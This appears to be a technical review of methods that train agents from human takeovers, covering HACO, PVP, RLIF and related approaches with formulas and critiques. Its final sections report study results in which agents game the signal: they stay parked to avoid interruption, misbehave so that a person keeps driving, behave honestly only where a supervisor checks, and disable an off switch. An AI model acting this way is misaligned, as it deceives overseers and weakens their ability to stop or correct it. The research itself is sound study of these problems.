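Their theory separates how well a person acts from how well the person judges. The person takes over with high probability when their own action would be better than the agent's by more than δ, according to a *reference policy* that represents their judgement. If V* is the expected return of the best possible policy, the learned policy falls short of it by at most

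$$\min\bigl(V^{*}-V_{\text{judgement}},\;V^{*}-V_{\text{action}}\bigr)+\frac{\delta\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the person's two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger replaces the minimum with V* − V_action. Suppose the best policy earns 100, the person's driving earns 88, their judgement matches that of a driver who earns 95, and the last term is 5. The shortfall is at most 10 for RLIF and 17 for DAgger.

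The theorem also assumes that the person would not take over from an agent that drove the way they do. This limits how much worse they can drive than the standard they use to judge the agent, so the theory does little to explain the team's most striking results, which came from very poor experts.

The table shows those results for three simulated tasks. A score of 100 in the walking and hopping tasks matches a near-optimal policy, and the pen-turning scores are success rates in per cent. Each method had 100 rounds of five runs, so the scores measure how good the agents became, not how fast they learned.

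| Task (score of the expert) | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen (about 10) | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Walking (about 20) | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Hopping (about 15) | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

A simulated expert that could barely walk taught an agent to walk almost perfectly. But a separate set of action values, which Luo and colleagues had trained to a near-optimal level, determined when the expert took over. With action values of medium quality, the walking score fell from 103 to 67, and with poor ones it fell to 34. HG-DAgger and DAgger didn't use these values, and their expert took over when its action differed enough from the agent's. The experiment shows that good timing can make up for bad corrections, but it doesn't establish that people's timing is this good.

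Luo and colleagues also had a person teach a real robot arm. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded in all 20 test trials. Training took six rounds and 20 minutes, including pauses and computation. The arm also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success after seven rounds.

### Agents that only avoid interruption

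Under RLIF, an agent that nobody interrupts earns a total reward of 0, the highest possible. If the instructor never takes over when a car stays parked, staying parked is an optimal policy. The instructor therefore has to take over when the agent makes too little progress as well as when it does something dangerous.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed a related problem when they trained a simulated robot to open a cabinet. With the original RLIF reward, the robot did as well for the first 3,000 steps as it did with a version that also rewarded success and penalized safety violations, but then it rapidly got worse. The team attribute the decline to the robot learning mainly to avoid takeovers, with nothing to guide it towards the goal.

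Some early systems combined interruptions with a measure of progress. Kendall and colleagues (2018) rewarded a driving system for the distance it covered between *disengagements*, the moments when a safety driver takes back control, so a parked car earned no reward. According to Luo and colleagues, the navigation robot built by Kahn and colleagues (2020) learned to predict the states where a person would halt it and then avoided them. Such a robot can learn from the interruption alone, without using what the person did next.

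Another option is to keep an ordinary driving reward and subtract something for each takeover. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car 10 points for finishing, −10 for a collision, and smaller penalties for driving at the wrong speed or steering abruptly. They also subtracted 10 points at the first step of each takeover:

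$$r_{\text{new}} = r + r_{\text{pen}}\cdot[\text{a takeover starts at this step}], \qquad r_{\text{pen}}=-10$$

The penalty falls on the person's first action in a takeover. Later steps carry no penalty because the person is already driving. The agent's earlier actions receive the penalty only through the discounted return. With the team's γ of 0.95, the action just before the takeover loses 9.5 points.

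Wu and colleagues try to prove that this penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. They treat it as potential-based shaping and give every unacceptable state a potential of −10/0.95, or about −10.53. Entering such a state then subtracts 0.95 × 10.53 = 10 points, as intended. But the same formula adds 10.53 points when the car returns to an acceptable state, which after discounting cancels the penalty. The reward they use never adds these points back, and the proof leaves out the step where that would happen. The guarantee therefore does not apply, and the penalty can change which policy is best. That change may even be desirable if people's takeovers reflect something the driving reward omits, such as passenger comfort.

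The proof also requires the person to judge each state the same way every time. Wu and colleagues accept that this is hard in practice, since people get tired and differ from one another.

Their full method learned much faster than earlier ones. In a left turn across traffic, it matched the competing methods' best final reward in fewer than 50 runs, which the team describes as an improvement of over 700 per cent in learning efficiency. In a traffic jam, the improvement was over 120 per cent. We can learn little about the penalty from these figures, because two of the competing methods also used one. The slower of those two combined a penalty with human control but did not copy the person's actions. The team used a program that imitated human driving and followed fixed rules for when to take over, so every method had a perfectly consistent teacher.

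### Predicting when a person will step in

Whether someone takes over depends on more than how badly the agent is doing. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. The person also has to predict what the robot will do next, since waiting to see may be too late. If taking over requires a lot of effort, the person will tolerate worse behaviour before doing so.

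MILE turns these considerations into a probability:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \text{cdf}\Bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a_{\text{expected}})\bigr]-c\Bigr)$$

Q(s, a_human) is the value of the person's own action, the expectation is over what they think the robot will do, and c is the effort of stepping in. The cumulative normal distribution, cdf, converts any number into a probability. It gives 50 per cent at 0, 84 per cent at 1 and 16 per cent at −1.

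Suppose c is 2 and moving the robot safely away is worth 5. If the jar is glass, the person expects the robot's movement to be worth 2, so the number in brackets is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 and they take over with 84 per cent probability. If the jar is plastic, they expect the same movement to be worth 4, so the number is 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 and the probability falls to 16 per cent.

The robot does not know these values. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions more often, and that the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. This lets them replace Q with the policy the robot is learning. A second network represents what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to predict when takeovers happen, and also adjusts the policy to copy the person's actions.

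The model also learns when the human doesn't take over. If it gave a takeover a probability of 84 per cent and none came, the loss is −ln 0.16, or about 1.8. Training reduces this loss by raising how acceptable the model rates the robot's expected action compared with the alternatives. If the takeover did come, the loss is only 0.17 and training changes the model little. EIL would treat the absence of a takeover the same way whether or not the model expected one.

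In four simulated tasks with 15 training runs each, MILE matched or beat five other methods, including HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF. RLIF gave unreliable results, which Korkmaz and Bıyık attributed to the small amount of data. But the test favoured MILE, because MILE's own formula determined when the simulated expert took over.

The experiment with a real robot and person had no such advantage. The robot had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole, starting from a mediocre policy trained on 120 demonstrations. It reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three runs each, while three imitation methods barely improved. In a further study with ten participants, the model predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network.

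MILE uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık showed participants three runs beforehand, but if a person misjudges the robot, the model will infer the wrong thing from when they step in.

### When the timing is unreliable

EIL and RLIF both depend on the person stepping in at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch videos of robot failures several times, and more than half of their takeover times shifted by over a third of a second between viewings. The same action may therefore lead to a penalty one time and not another. An ordinary critic averages these outcomes into a single number, which hides the risk.

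GAINS learns the whole range of possible returns. It samples several actions from its policy and ranks them by the average of their worse outcomes. Suppose action A always returns 4, while action B has an equal chance of ending in success, with a return of 10, or a takeover, with a return of −1. B has the higher average, 4.5, but over the worse half of outcomes A averages 4 and B averages −1, so the robot chooses A. During training, GAINS also discards the highest return estimates because critics tend to overestimate returns.

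The reward is 10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the step before a takeover. In the simulated tests, human operators decided when to take over, but trained policies supplied the corrections. All the methods therefore had corrections of the same quality and differed mainly in how they used them.

GAINS succeeded in 94 per cent of trials on a long box-arranging task. Zhang and colleagues report this as 44 per cent better than RLIF with the same success reward and 75 per cent better than Sirius. On two easier tasks, a method that mostly copies good actions did about as well. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes.

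Some of this improvement has little to do with inconsistent timing. Removing the cautious choice of actions reduced success at arranging boxes by 13.4 per cent and increased safety violations by 28 on average. Replacing a training setting matched to the size of the success reward with the usual one reduced success by 30.7 per cent. The team didn't compare more and less consistent operators, so the results show that GAINS works with human timing but not how much inconsistency it can tolerate.

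### Reactions that nobody intended as feedback

Some researchers use "implicit feedback" for signals that people give off without meaning to teach. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to interpret the facial expressions of people watching an agent. They note that others use the term for what a person implies by staying silent. That second sense is closer to the term's meaning in EIL.

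In the main task, 17 people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score. The researchers told them only that cameras were recording their reactions for research.

Faces were hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three objects by value. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, they averaged 0.21. Only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance. The trained network could still use live reactions to improve the taxi's driving, and it could also rate a robot that sorted cans for recycling, a task it had not been trained on.

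Facial reactions require no effort from the person and can show displeasure too mild to prompt a takeover. But they can come before or after the event they relate to, and a smile can mean amusement or frustration. A takeover is easier to interpret, and it also changes what the car does next.

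## Learning action values from takeovers without a reward function

EIL compares the actions available in one state without accounting for later states. RLIF does account for them, but it learns only from a penalty. Some driving methods combine both kinds of comparison by fitting action values to the choices people make during takeovers, then passing those values back to earlier states as Q-learning does with rewards. Researchers call the result a *proxy value* because it replaces the value that a reward function would provide.

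### Two actions for the same state

The log of a takeover pairs the person's action, $a_h$, with the agent's rejected one, $a_n$. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used this pair to train HACO, the method on which HAIM-DRL builds. For every step under human control, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)$$

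Training lowers the value of the agent's action and raises the value of the person's action. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values, so it keeps falling as they move apart and does not limit their size.

Peng and colleagues gave the values fixed targets. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), labels the person's action +1 and the agent's −1:

$$\ell_{\text{PV}} = \bigl(Q(s,a_h)-1\bigr)^2 + \bigl(Q(s,a_n)+1\bigr)^2$$

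Suppose the agent is heading for a parked van and the instructor steers left. If the network currently values "left" at 0.1 and "straight" at 0.2, the loss is 0.81 + 1.44 = 2.25. Multiplying out the brackets shows how the two methods are related:

$$\ell_{\text{PV}} = Q(s,a_h)^2 + Q(s,a_n)^2 + 2 + 2\,\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr)$$

The last term is twice HACO's loss. The squared terms penalize large values. When Peng and colleagues removed the squared terms, their agent's success rate in the CARLA simulator fell from 73 to 27 per cent, though they ran this test only once.

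Both losses assume that the agent's action was worse than the person's. If the agent was already steering left just as the person does, PVP labels the same action both +1 and −1, and the loss is smallest when that action's value is 0. The assumption can also fail when a person reacts to more than the latest action. *Q-OIL* (2026) models the decision to intervene as depending on the agent's progress over time as well as the current state. If someone takes over because the car has been stuck for ten seconds, the action at that moment may be no worse than the ones before it.

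### Passing values back to earlier states

Takeovers label only the states where they happen. To reach the others, PVP uses the Q-learning update with the reward removed:

$$\ell_{\text{TD}} = \Bigl(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\Bigr)^2$$

Suppose the agent drives through states A and B to C, where the instructor takes over and steers left. With γ = 0.9, the values become:

| State | Action | Driver | Proxy value |
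|---|---|---|---|
| A | Straight on to B | Agent | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| B | Straight on to C | Agent | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| C | Left | Human | +1 (label) |
| C | Straight on | Agent, overridden | −1 (label) |

The agent therefore learns something about A and B, where nobody intervened. Without this update, PVP's success rate in the MetaDrive simulator was 22 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the full method.

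The update also applies to the person's own actions, where it conflicts slightly with the labels. If the person stays in control for another step, the earlier action is labeled 1, but the update gives it a target of 0.9. If the two are weighted equally, the action's value settles at 0.95.

Takeovers become rarer as the agent improves, so its own steps soon dominate the data. Peng and colleagues found that the car could lose the ability to pull away at the start of a drive, even after several demonstrations, because pulling away takes only a few steps. PVP therefore fills half of each training batch with human-controlled steps, as IWR does. The success rate in CARLA fell to 33 per cent without this balance, and to the same level when the team discarded the agent's uninterrupted steps.

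HACO and PVP also explore differently. HACO encourages the agent to vary its actions wherever the person allows it, while PVP always picks the action with the highest value. Participants had told the PVP team that random movements were tiring to watch and hard to correct. In CARLA, a version of PVP with random actions needed 12,300 steps under human control, compared with 6,600 for standard PVP, and succeeded on only 20 per cent of drives.

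### Why a reward for human-controlled steps fails

If each human action earned a reward of +1 and each rejected action a reward of −1, ordinary Q-learning could not use the −1. Q-learning needs to know which state followed an action, and the rejected action was never taken. Taking it to find out would mean driving into the van.

That leaves only the +1, and an agent can collect it by getting into trouble. With γ = 0.9, a takeover lasting five steps is worth

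$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 \approx 4.1$$

when it begins. The agent's action that led to it is worth 0.9 × 4.1, or about 3.7. If the agent drives safely by itself and never needs help, it earns nothing. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that an agent with this reward learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. It kept behaving badly so that the person would keep driving.

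PVP's labels do not add up in this way. The person's action has a target of 1 whether the takeover lasts one step or fifty, and the action that triggered the takeover has a target of −1.

In the table above, driving from B to C has a value of 0.9 even though it led straight to an emergency. This weakness arises because PVP bases a state's value on the best known way out of it. Like the agent at the two junctions in the previous section, the car has no reason to avoid C once someone has shown it how to escape. Peng and colleagues advised participants to do all the driving in the first one or two runs, which is a safeguard because it gives high values to ordinary driving too. Their agents needed fewer takeovers as training went on, although PVP does not explicitly penalize takeovers.

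### Putting a cost on takeovers

HACO does have such a cost. When it was removed, the agent drove straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of its test drives, in which nobody was there to take over. Li and colleagues think the agent had learned to rely on being rescued, because human corrections near the edge had raised the proxy values there.

A 1-point penalty at the start of each takeover did not solve the problem in that test. The agent stayed at its starting point and again completed no drives. Li and colleagues attribute this to human reaction time. If the car drifts towards a barrier and starts to correct itself just as the instructor takes over, the penalty falls on the correction, and the agent learns that steering away from barriers is bad. As with RLIF, a parked car may also avoid the penalty if the instructor leaves it alone.

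HACO's solution is to make the cost depend on how much the two actions differ:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the actions, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the actions point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

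Suppose the instructor steers left and brakes hard, which we write as (−0.6, −0.8). If the agent was accelerating straight ahead, (0, 1), the cosine is −0.8 and the cost is 1.8. If it was already steering left and braking at half that strength, (−0.3, −0.4), the cosine is 1 and the cost is 0. This avoids penalizing the agent when it was already making the right correction, but the cosine ignores how strong an action is. An agent that brakes half as hard as it should incurs a cost of 0, even if that is too little to avoid a crash.

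Only the first step of a takeover carries a cost. A separate set of action values, $Q^{\text{int}}$, estimates the total discounted cost of future takeovers:

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s,a) = C(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q^{\text{int}}(s',a')\bigr]$$

where a′ is the agent's own choice in the next state. The policy then learns to maximize

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)$$

The middle term encourages varied actions, and α sets its weight. An action that leads into trouble is now penalized even if a way out exists, which addresses the weakness at state C.

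The version that worked included the cosine cost, but the evidence that this cost helps is thin because Li and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, with one person supervising. The agent did worse when the person took over less often and drove for longer each time, completing 40 per cent of its drives, compared with 83 per cent under the standard procedure.

### Results in driving simulators

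Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 MetaDrive road layouts and tested it without human help on 50 others. During training, a person at a steering wheel took over by pressing a paddle. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 environment steps, of which the person controlled 8,316. The agent succeeded on an average of 83 per cent of test drives across three runs. SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 82 per cent using MetaDrive's reward function and up to a million training steps.

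Imitation did much worse. The team recorded an hour of expert driving, about 36,000 steps, and cloning it gave a success rate of 1 per cent. Two takeover methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, started from 30,000 of those steps and then had 20,000 more with takeovers. HG-DAgger reached 4 per cent and IWR reached 64 per cent.

In CARLA, HACO learned from camera-like overhead images in ten minutes and 8,000 environment steps. It then completed 35 per cent of drives in a town it had not seen. This is a poor result, but it matches PPO's after 500,000 steps of training with a reward function.

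The HACO agents were also overcautious, driving slowly and often giving way at junctions. This is consistent with their lower score on MetaDrive's reward function, which includes speed. HACO scored 349 and SAC 387, although they reached the destination equally often. Li and colleagues attribute the caution to the instructors, who usually slowed the car to get it out of trouble. An agent that learns action values from takeovers can therefore learn to drive in ordinary conditions the way people drive in emergencies.

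Peng and colleagues reported a large improvement over HACO, but its size depends on which HACO results we use. The table shows MetaDrive success rates from the original HACO study and from the repeat of it for the PVP paper.

| Method | Controls | Environment steps | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, original study | Wheel | 30,000 | 8,300 | 83% |
| HACO, repeat | Wheel | 40,000 | 21,200 | 36% |
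| HACO, repeat | Keyboard | 40,000 | 19,200 | 14% |
| HACO, repeat | Gamepad | 40,000 | 28,400 | 0% |
| PVP | Wheel | 40,000 | 10,300 | 81% |
| PVP | Keyboard | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% |
| PVP | Gamepad | 40,000 | 7,400 | 92% |

Li, Peng and Zhou worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with HACO is an unlikely cause of the gap. Peng and colleagues point to the controls. People using a gamepad tend to push the stick as far as it goes, and because HACO's values have no limit, the agent quickly learns to copy these extreme movements. That may explain the gamepad result, but not why HACO fell from 83 to 36 per cent with a wheel. The settings also differed, with a pair loss weight of 10 and batches of 1,024 steps in the original study, and a weight of 1 and batches of 128 in the repeat. The repeated HACO runs were also single trials.

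PVP is clearly more reliable than HACO across control devices, but it does not clearly beat HACO's best result. There, HACO reached a similar success rate to PVP with a wheel, using fewer steps under human control.

In Grand Theft Auto V, the standard algorithm TD3 needed 300,000 steps to drive about as well as PVP did after 20,000. In a grid world, PVP learned to find and open a door, while DQN, a standard algorithm for tasks with a few distinct actions, failed. Adding the simulator's reward to PVP did not help in MetaDrive or CARLA. As in the IWR study, the team reported only its best saved agents, which inflates the scores.

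### What the person adds during training

The input device also affected safety. The roughly 77 training crashes reported for PVP in the first section happened with a keyboard. Its agents crashed 21 times with a gamepad and 12 times with a steering wheel. The wheel result works out to 0.3 crashes per thousand steps, well below TD3's 1.7. It is better evidence than the keyboard result that takeovers make each training step safer, though it comes from one run.

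Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the car does something the person would object to. Suppose the person fails to stop a bad action with probability κ per step, drives badly with probability at most ε in any state, and controls a share ψ of the steps. The probability of a bad action at each step is then at most

$$\kappa + \varepsilon\psi$$

If κ is 0.002, ε is 0.001 and the person drives 37 per cent of the time (ψ = 0.37), the limit is 0.00237, or about 95 bad actions in 40,000 steps. As ψ falls, the person's driving matters less, and the result depends mainly on how reliably they notice trouble. The limit applies only while someone is supervising, not to the finished agent.

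In the user study, five students aged 20 to 30, all with driving licences, trained agents with four methods in random order. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on how well the agent followed their intentions, how well it performed and how relaxed they felt.

| Method | Followed intentions | Performance | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
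| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Participants found HACO the most stressful, which fits the complaints about jerky agents. PVP's lead over IWR on the last question is too small to mean much with only five participants.

With PVP, a person still drives for much of the training. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) tries to reduce this burden. It keeps the +1 and −1 labels but learns a range of possible values for each action, and it uses a second set of values to estimate how confident the policy is.

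### Learning on real robots in 15 minutes

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP for a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. Their version, PVP4Real, adds behaviour cloning on the takeovers. The policy minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\bigl[\ln \pi(a_h \mid s)\bigr]$$

so it moves towards actions with high proxy values and also directly towards what the person did. This keeps the policy close to human behaviour while the values are still poor.

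Each robot acted five times a second for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. Including computation and handling, training took up to 15 minutes. It used no simulator, reward function or pretrained policy, although the person-following task used an existing program to locate the person in the image.

The delivery robot learned to move along a corridor using colour and depth images. The team compared it with a policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of demonstrations, so the person spent a similar amount of time on each method. The success rates below are from 20 trials per test.

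| Corridor test | Cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for someone who steps out | 60% | 100% |

The robot trained by cloning often got stuck facing a wall, which good demonstrations rarely contain. In the other task, both robots had to follow a person. When the person turned sharply, which nobody had done during training, the four-legged robot succeeded every time with PVP4Real and never with cloning.

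These results show that takeovers can beat demonstrations on a real robot with the same amount of human attention, but they don't establish that the proxy values are the reason, because the robot experiments did not include HG-DAgger or IWR. A comparison of takeover methods in MetaDrive used a simulated expert and eight runs per method. PVP4Real completed more drives than EIL and HACO with less help from the expert, and it needed less help than the original PVP.

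### Applying one correction to predicted states

When a person takes over early, the car stays out of danger, but it also stays out of the states where the agent most needs to learn. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this with a method called PPL, which predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, or one second, if the agent repeated its current action. PPL draws this path on the screen, and the person takes over if the path ends badly.

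PPL then applies the correction to the first few predicted states as well. Suppose the agent wants to go straight and the instructor steers left. With a horizon of four steps, PPL records that "left" is better than "straight" in each of the next four predicted states, although the car never reaches them. It has no proxy values and trains the policy directly on these preferences:

$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(\ln \pi(a_h\mid \tilde s)\,-\,\ln \pi(a_n\mid \tilde s))}}$$

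This is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which an action's score is β times the logarithm of its probability. The state s̃ is a predicted one. If the policy is four times as likely to go straight as to turn left in s̃, and β is 0.1 as in the experiments, the formula gives "left" a 46.5 per cent chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.77, and training makes "left" more likely. PPL also clones the person's actions in the states the car actually visited.

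The horizon involves a trade-off. A short one covers few of the dangerous states. With a long one, the label may be wrong, because a gentle turn that avoids the van from 20 metres away will not avoid it from five. Cai and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall compared with the person is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{train}} + \delta_{\text{label}}} + \delta_{\text{states}}$$

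Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the training error, $\delta_{\text{label}}$ measures how much the recorded preferences differ from the person's real ones in those states, and $\delta_{\text{states}}$ measures the mismatch between the labelled states and those the agent visits. A longer horizon generally raises $\delta_{\text{label}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{states}}$. In MetaDrive, a horizon of four steps worked best.

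The table shows results with human experts in MetaDrive after only 10,000 environment steps. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

PVP trained for a quarter as many steps as in its own study, so the table compares early progress rather than final performance. PPL's training took 12 minutes. At this stage, PPL led on both environment steps and steps under human control.

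In tests with a simulated expert, the full method succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for cloning alone and 4 per cent for preferences alone, which suggests that adding preferences to cloning helps. Success fell to 38 per cent when random actions replaced the rejected ones, so the agent's own mistakes provide useful information. The method still succeeded 78 per cent of the time when the simulator's predictions were replaced with those of a simple model of the car's motion in which all other traffic stood still. PPL also beat the other methods on two simulated robot-arm tasks, but Cai and colleagues have not tested it on a real robot.

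### How learning algorithms respond to being overridden

In HACO and PVP, takeovers are the main source of information about the task. When an agent also has a reward function, takeovers can interfere with that function. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for bringing one in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to go out.

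Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts by treating the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own actions, so that it is no longer part of the environment. Whether the robot ignores the interruption then depends on how it estimates future reward. Q-learning assumes the best next action, while an algorithm called Sarsa uses the one that really happened, $a'$, even if a person forced it on the robot:

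$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning therefore values the trip as if nobody will interrupt it, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa includes the interrupted trips in its average, and the robot stays indoors. Sarsa can be given the same property as Q-learning with a small change, which is to use an action drawn from the robot's own policy in place of the forced one.

The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. The chance of an interruption can approach certainty only slowly, so that the agent sometimes sees what happens without one. A driving instructor who always stops the car at the edge of a cliff breaks this condition, because letting the car continue even once would be too dangerous.

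Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any rule that replaces an agent's actions. One of their experiments shows why counting takeovers can be misleading. An agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in either it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in the real task, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in the real task. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

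The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs. *Evolution strategies* try many variations of a policy and keep whatever earns the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat and is stopped | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would try to cheat | 1 |
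| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

The agent trained with evolution strategies behaves well only where the supervisor checks, so the supervisor never has to stop it. The supervisor stops the Q-learning agent every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that this agent is preferable despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong and fix the reward function.

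HACO's agents are trained to reduce takeovers, so a falling takeover rate is weak evidence that they drive well. An agent can also lower the rate by standing still, or by behaving well only in situations the instructor watches closely. Li and colleagues saw agents stand still, but their experiments show no sign of agents hiding bad behaviour. They also tested the trained agents on new roads without the instructor, which is a better measure than the takeover rate.

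Even in theory, avoiding interventions leads to good behaviour only if the person intervenes in suitable places. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies a learner that does not know the reward and an expert who can only press an emergency stop. The goal is to recover the expert's best policy, which requires conditions on when the expert presses the stop.

Ignoring every override can also be undesirable. Langlois and Everitt also tested the four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could halt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions often replaced its own. Q-learning and modified Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

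A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the two kinds of override differently. For the whisky, the log should pair the agent's intended action with what happened next, so that Q-learning treats the loss of control as a consequence of drinking. For the off switch, it should record the action that was carried out, so that Q-learning ignores the supervisor. Takeover systems that store both the intended and the executed action allow either choice.

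## Explicit and implicit intervention in HAIM-DRL: does it speed up learning?

HAIM-DRL, the driving method of Huang and colleagues, is HACO with an added penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car. The team calls human takeovers "explicit intervention" and the new penalty "implicit intervention", and credits both with faster convergence. HACO already had the takeovers, so comparing HAIM-DRL with HACO mostly tests the new penalty.

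### The argument from the driving school

HAIM stands for "human as AI mentor". Huang and colleagues argue that trial and error is slow and dangerous, and that human advice or judgements make training shorter but no less dangerous. Driving schools avoid both problems. A student first watches the instructor, then drives while the instructor is ready to take over, and later learns from other road users, such as a driver who honks when the student brakes suddenly.

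In HAIM-DRL, a person acts as the instructor, but no one plays the drivers behind the agent's car. A formula predicts how much the following cars will slow down, and HAIM-DRL penalizes the agent for that slowdown.

This is a good argument for takeovers, but a weaker one for the claim that the disturbance cost speeds up learning. A second training signal speeds up learning if it trains the same skill as the first, but the disturbance cost trains the agent to drive considerately, which is partly an additional skill.

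### Taking the wheel

Takeovers work as they do in HACO, with the same pair loss and takeover cost, which is meant to reduce the person's workload. The takeover cost can reduce the time spent steering, but somebody still has to watch throughout, and *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes continuous oversight as a heavy demand on operators that complicates large-scale use.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on danger during training. Suppose the person's own action is unsafe with probability at most ε, and the person fails to stop an unsafe action with probability at most κ. K′ measures how wide a range of actions the person tolerates. By the steps of the proof, the discounted number of unsafe actions is at most

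$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,K'\right]$$

The published theorem has ε² in the last term, but nothing in the proof produces the square. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, κ = 0.002 and K′ = 1, the limit is 10.2 without the square, while the published version gives 0.31. In this example, the guarantee is therefore about 33 times weaker than stated.

### Predicting the traffic behind

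To predict how other drivers will react, the team uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula from traffic research. A driver in this model speeds up towards a preferred speed and brakes when the gap ahead gets too small:

$$\text{acceleration}=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{d^{*}}{d}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad d^{*}=d_0+v\tau+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}b}}$$

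Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the preferred speed, d the gap, d* the gap the driver wants, and Δv how fast the gap is closing. HAIM-DRL uses a preferred speed of 15 m/s, a minimum gap d₀ of 5 m, a time gap τ of 1 s, and 4 m/s² for both the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate b. The exponent 4 is the usual choice.

Suppose a driver is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 metres behind the agent. If the agent is moving at the same speed, the driver wants a gap of 15 metres and accelerates at about 1 m/s². If the agent has slowed to 6 m/s, the driver wants 20 metres and brakes at about 0.8 m/s².

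The computer applies this formula to a line of five cars and assumes that the agent will repeat its current action for ten seconds. It then compares the predicted average speed of the five cars with their current average:

$$C^{\text{IM}}=1-e^{-(v_{\text{predicted}}-v_{\text{now}})}$$

This printed formula has the wrong sign. The agent learns to keep the cost low, so slowing the traffic should produce a positive cost.

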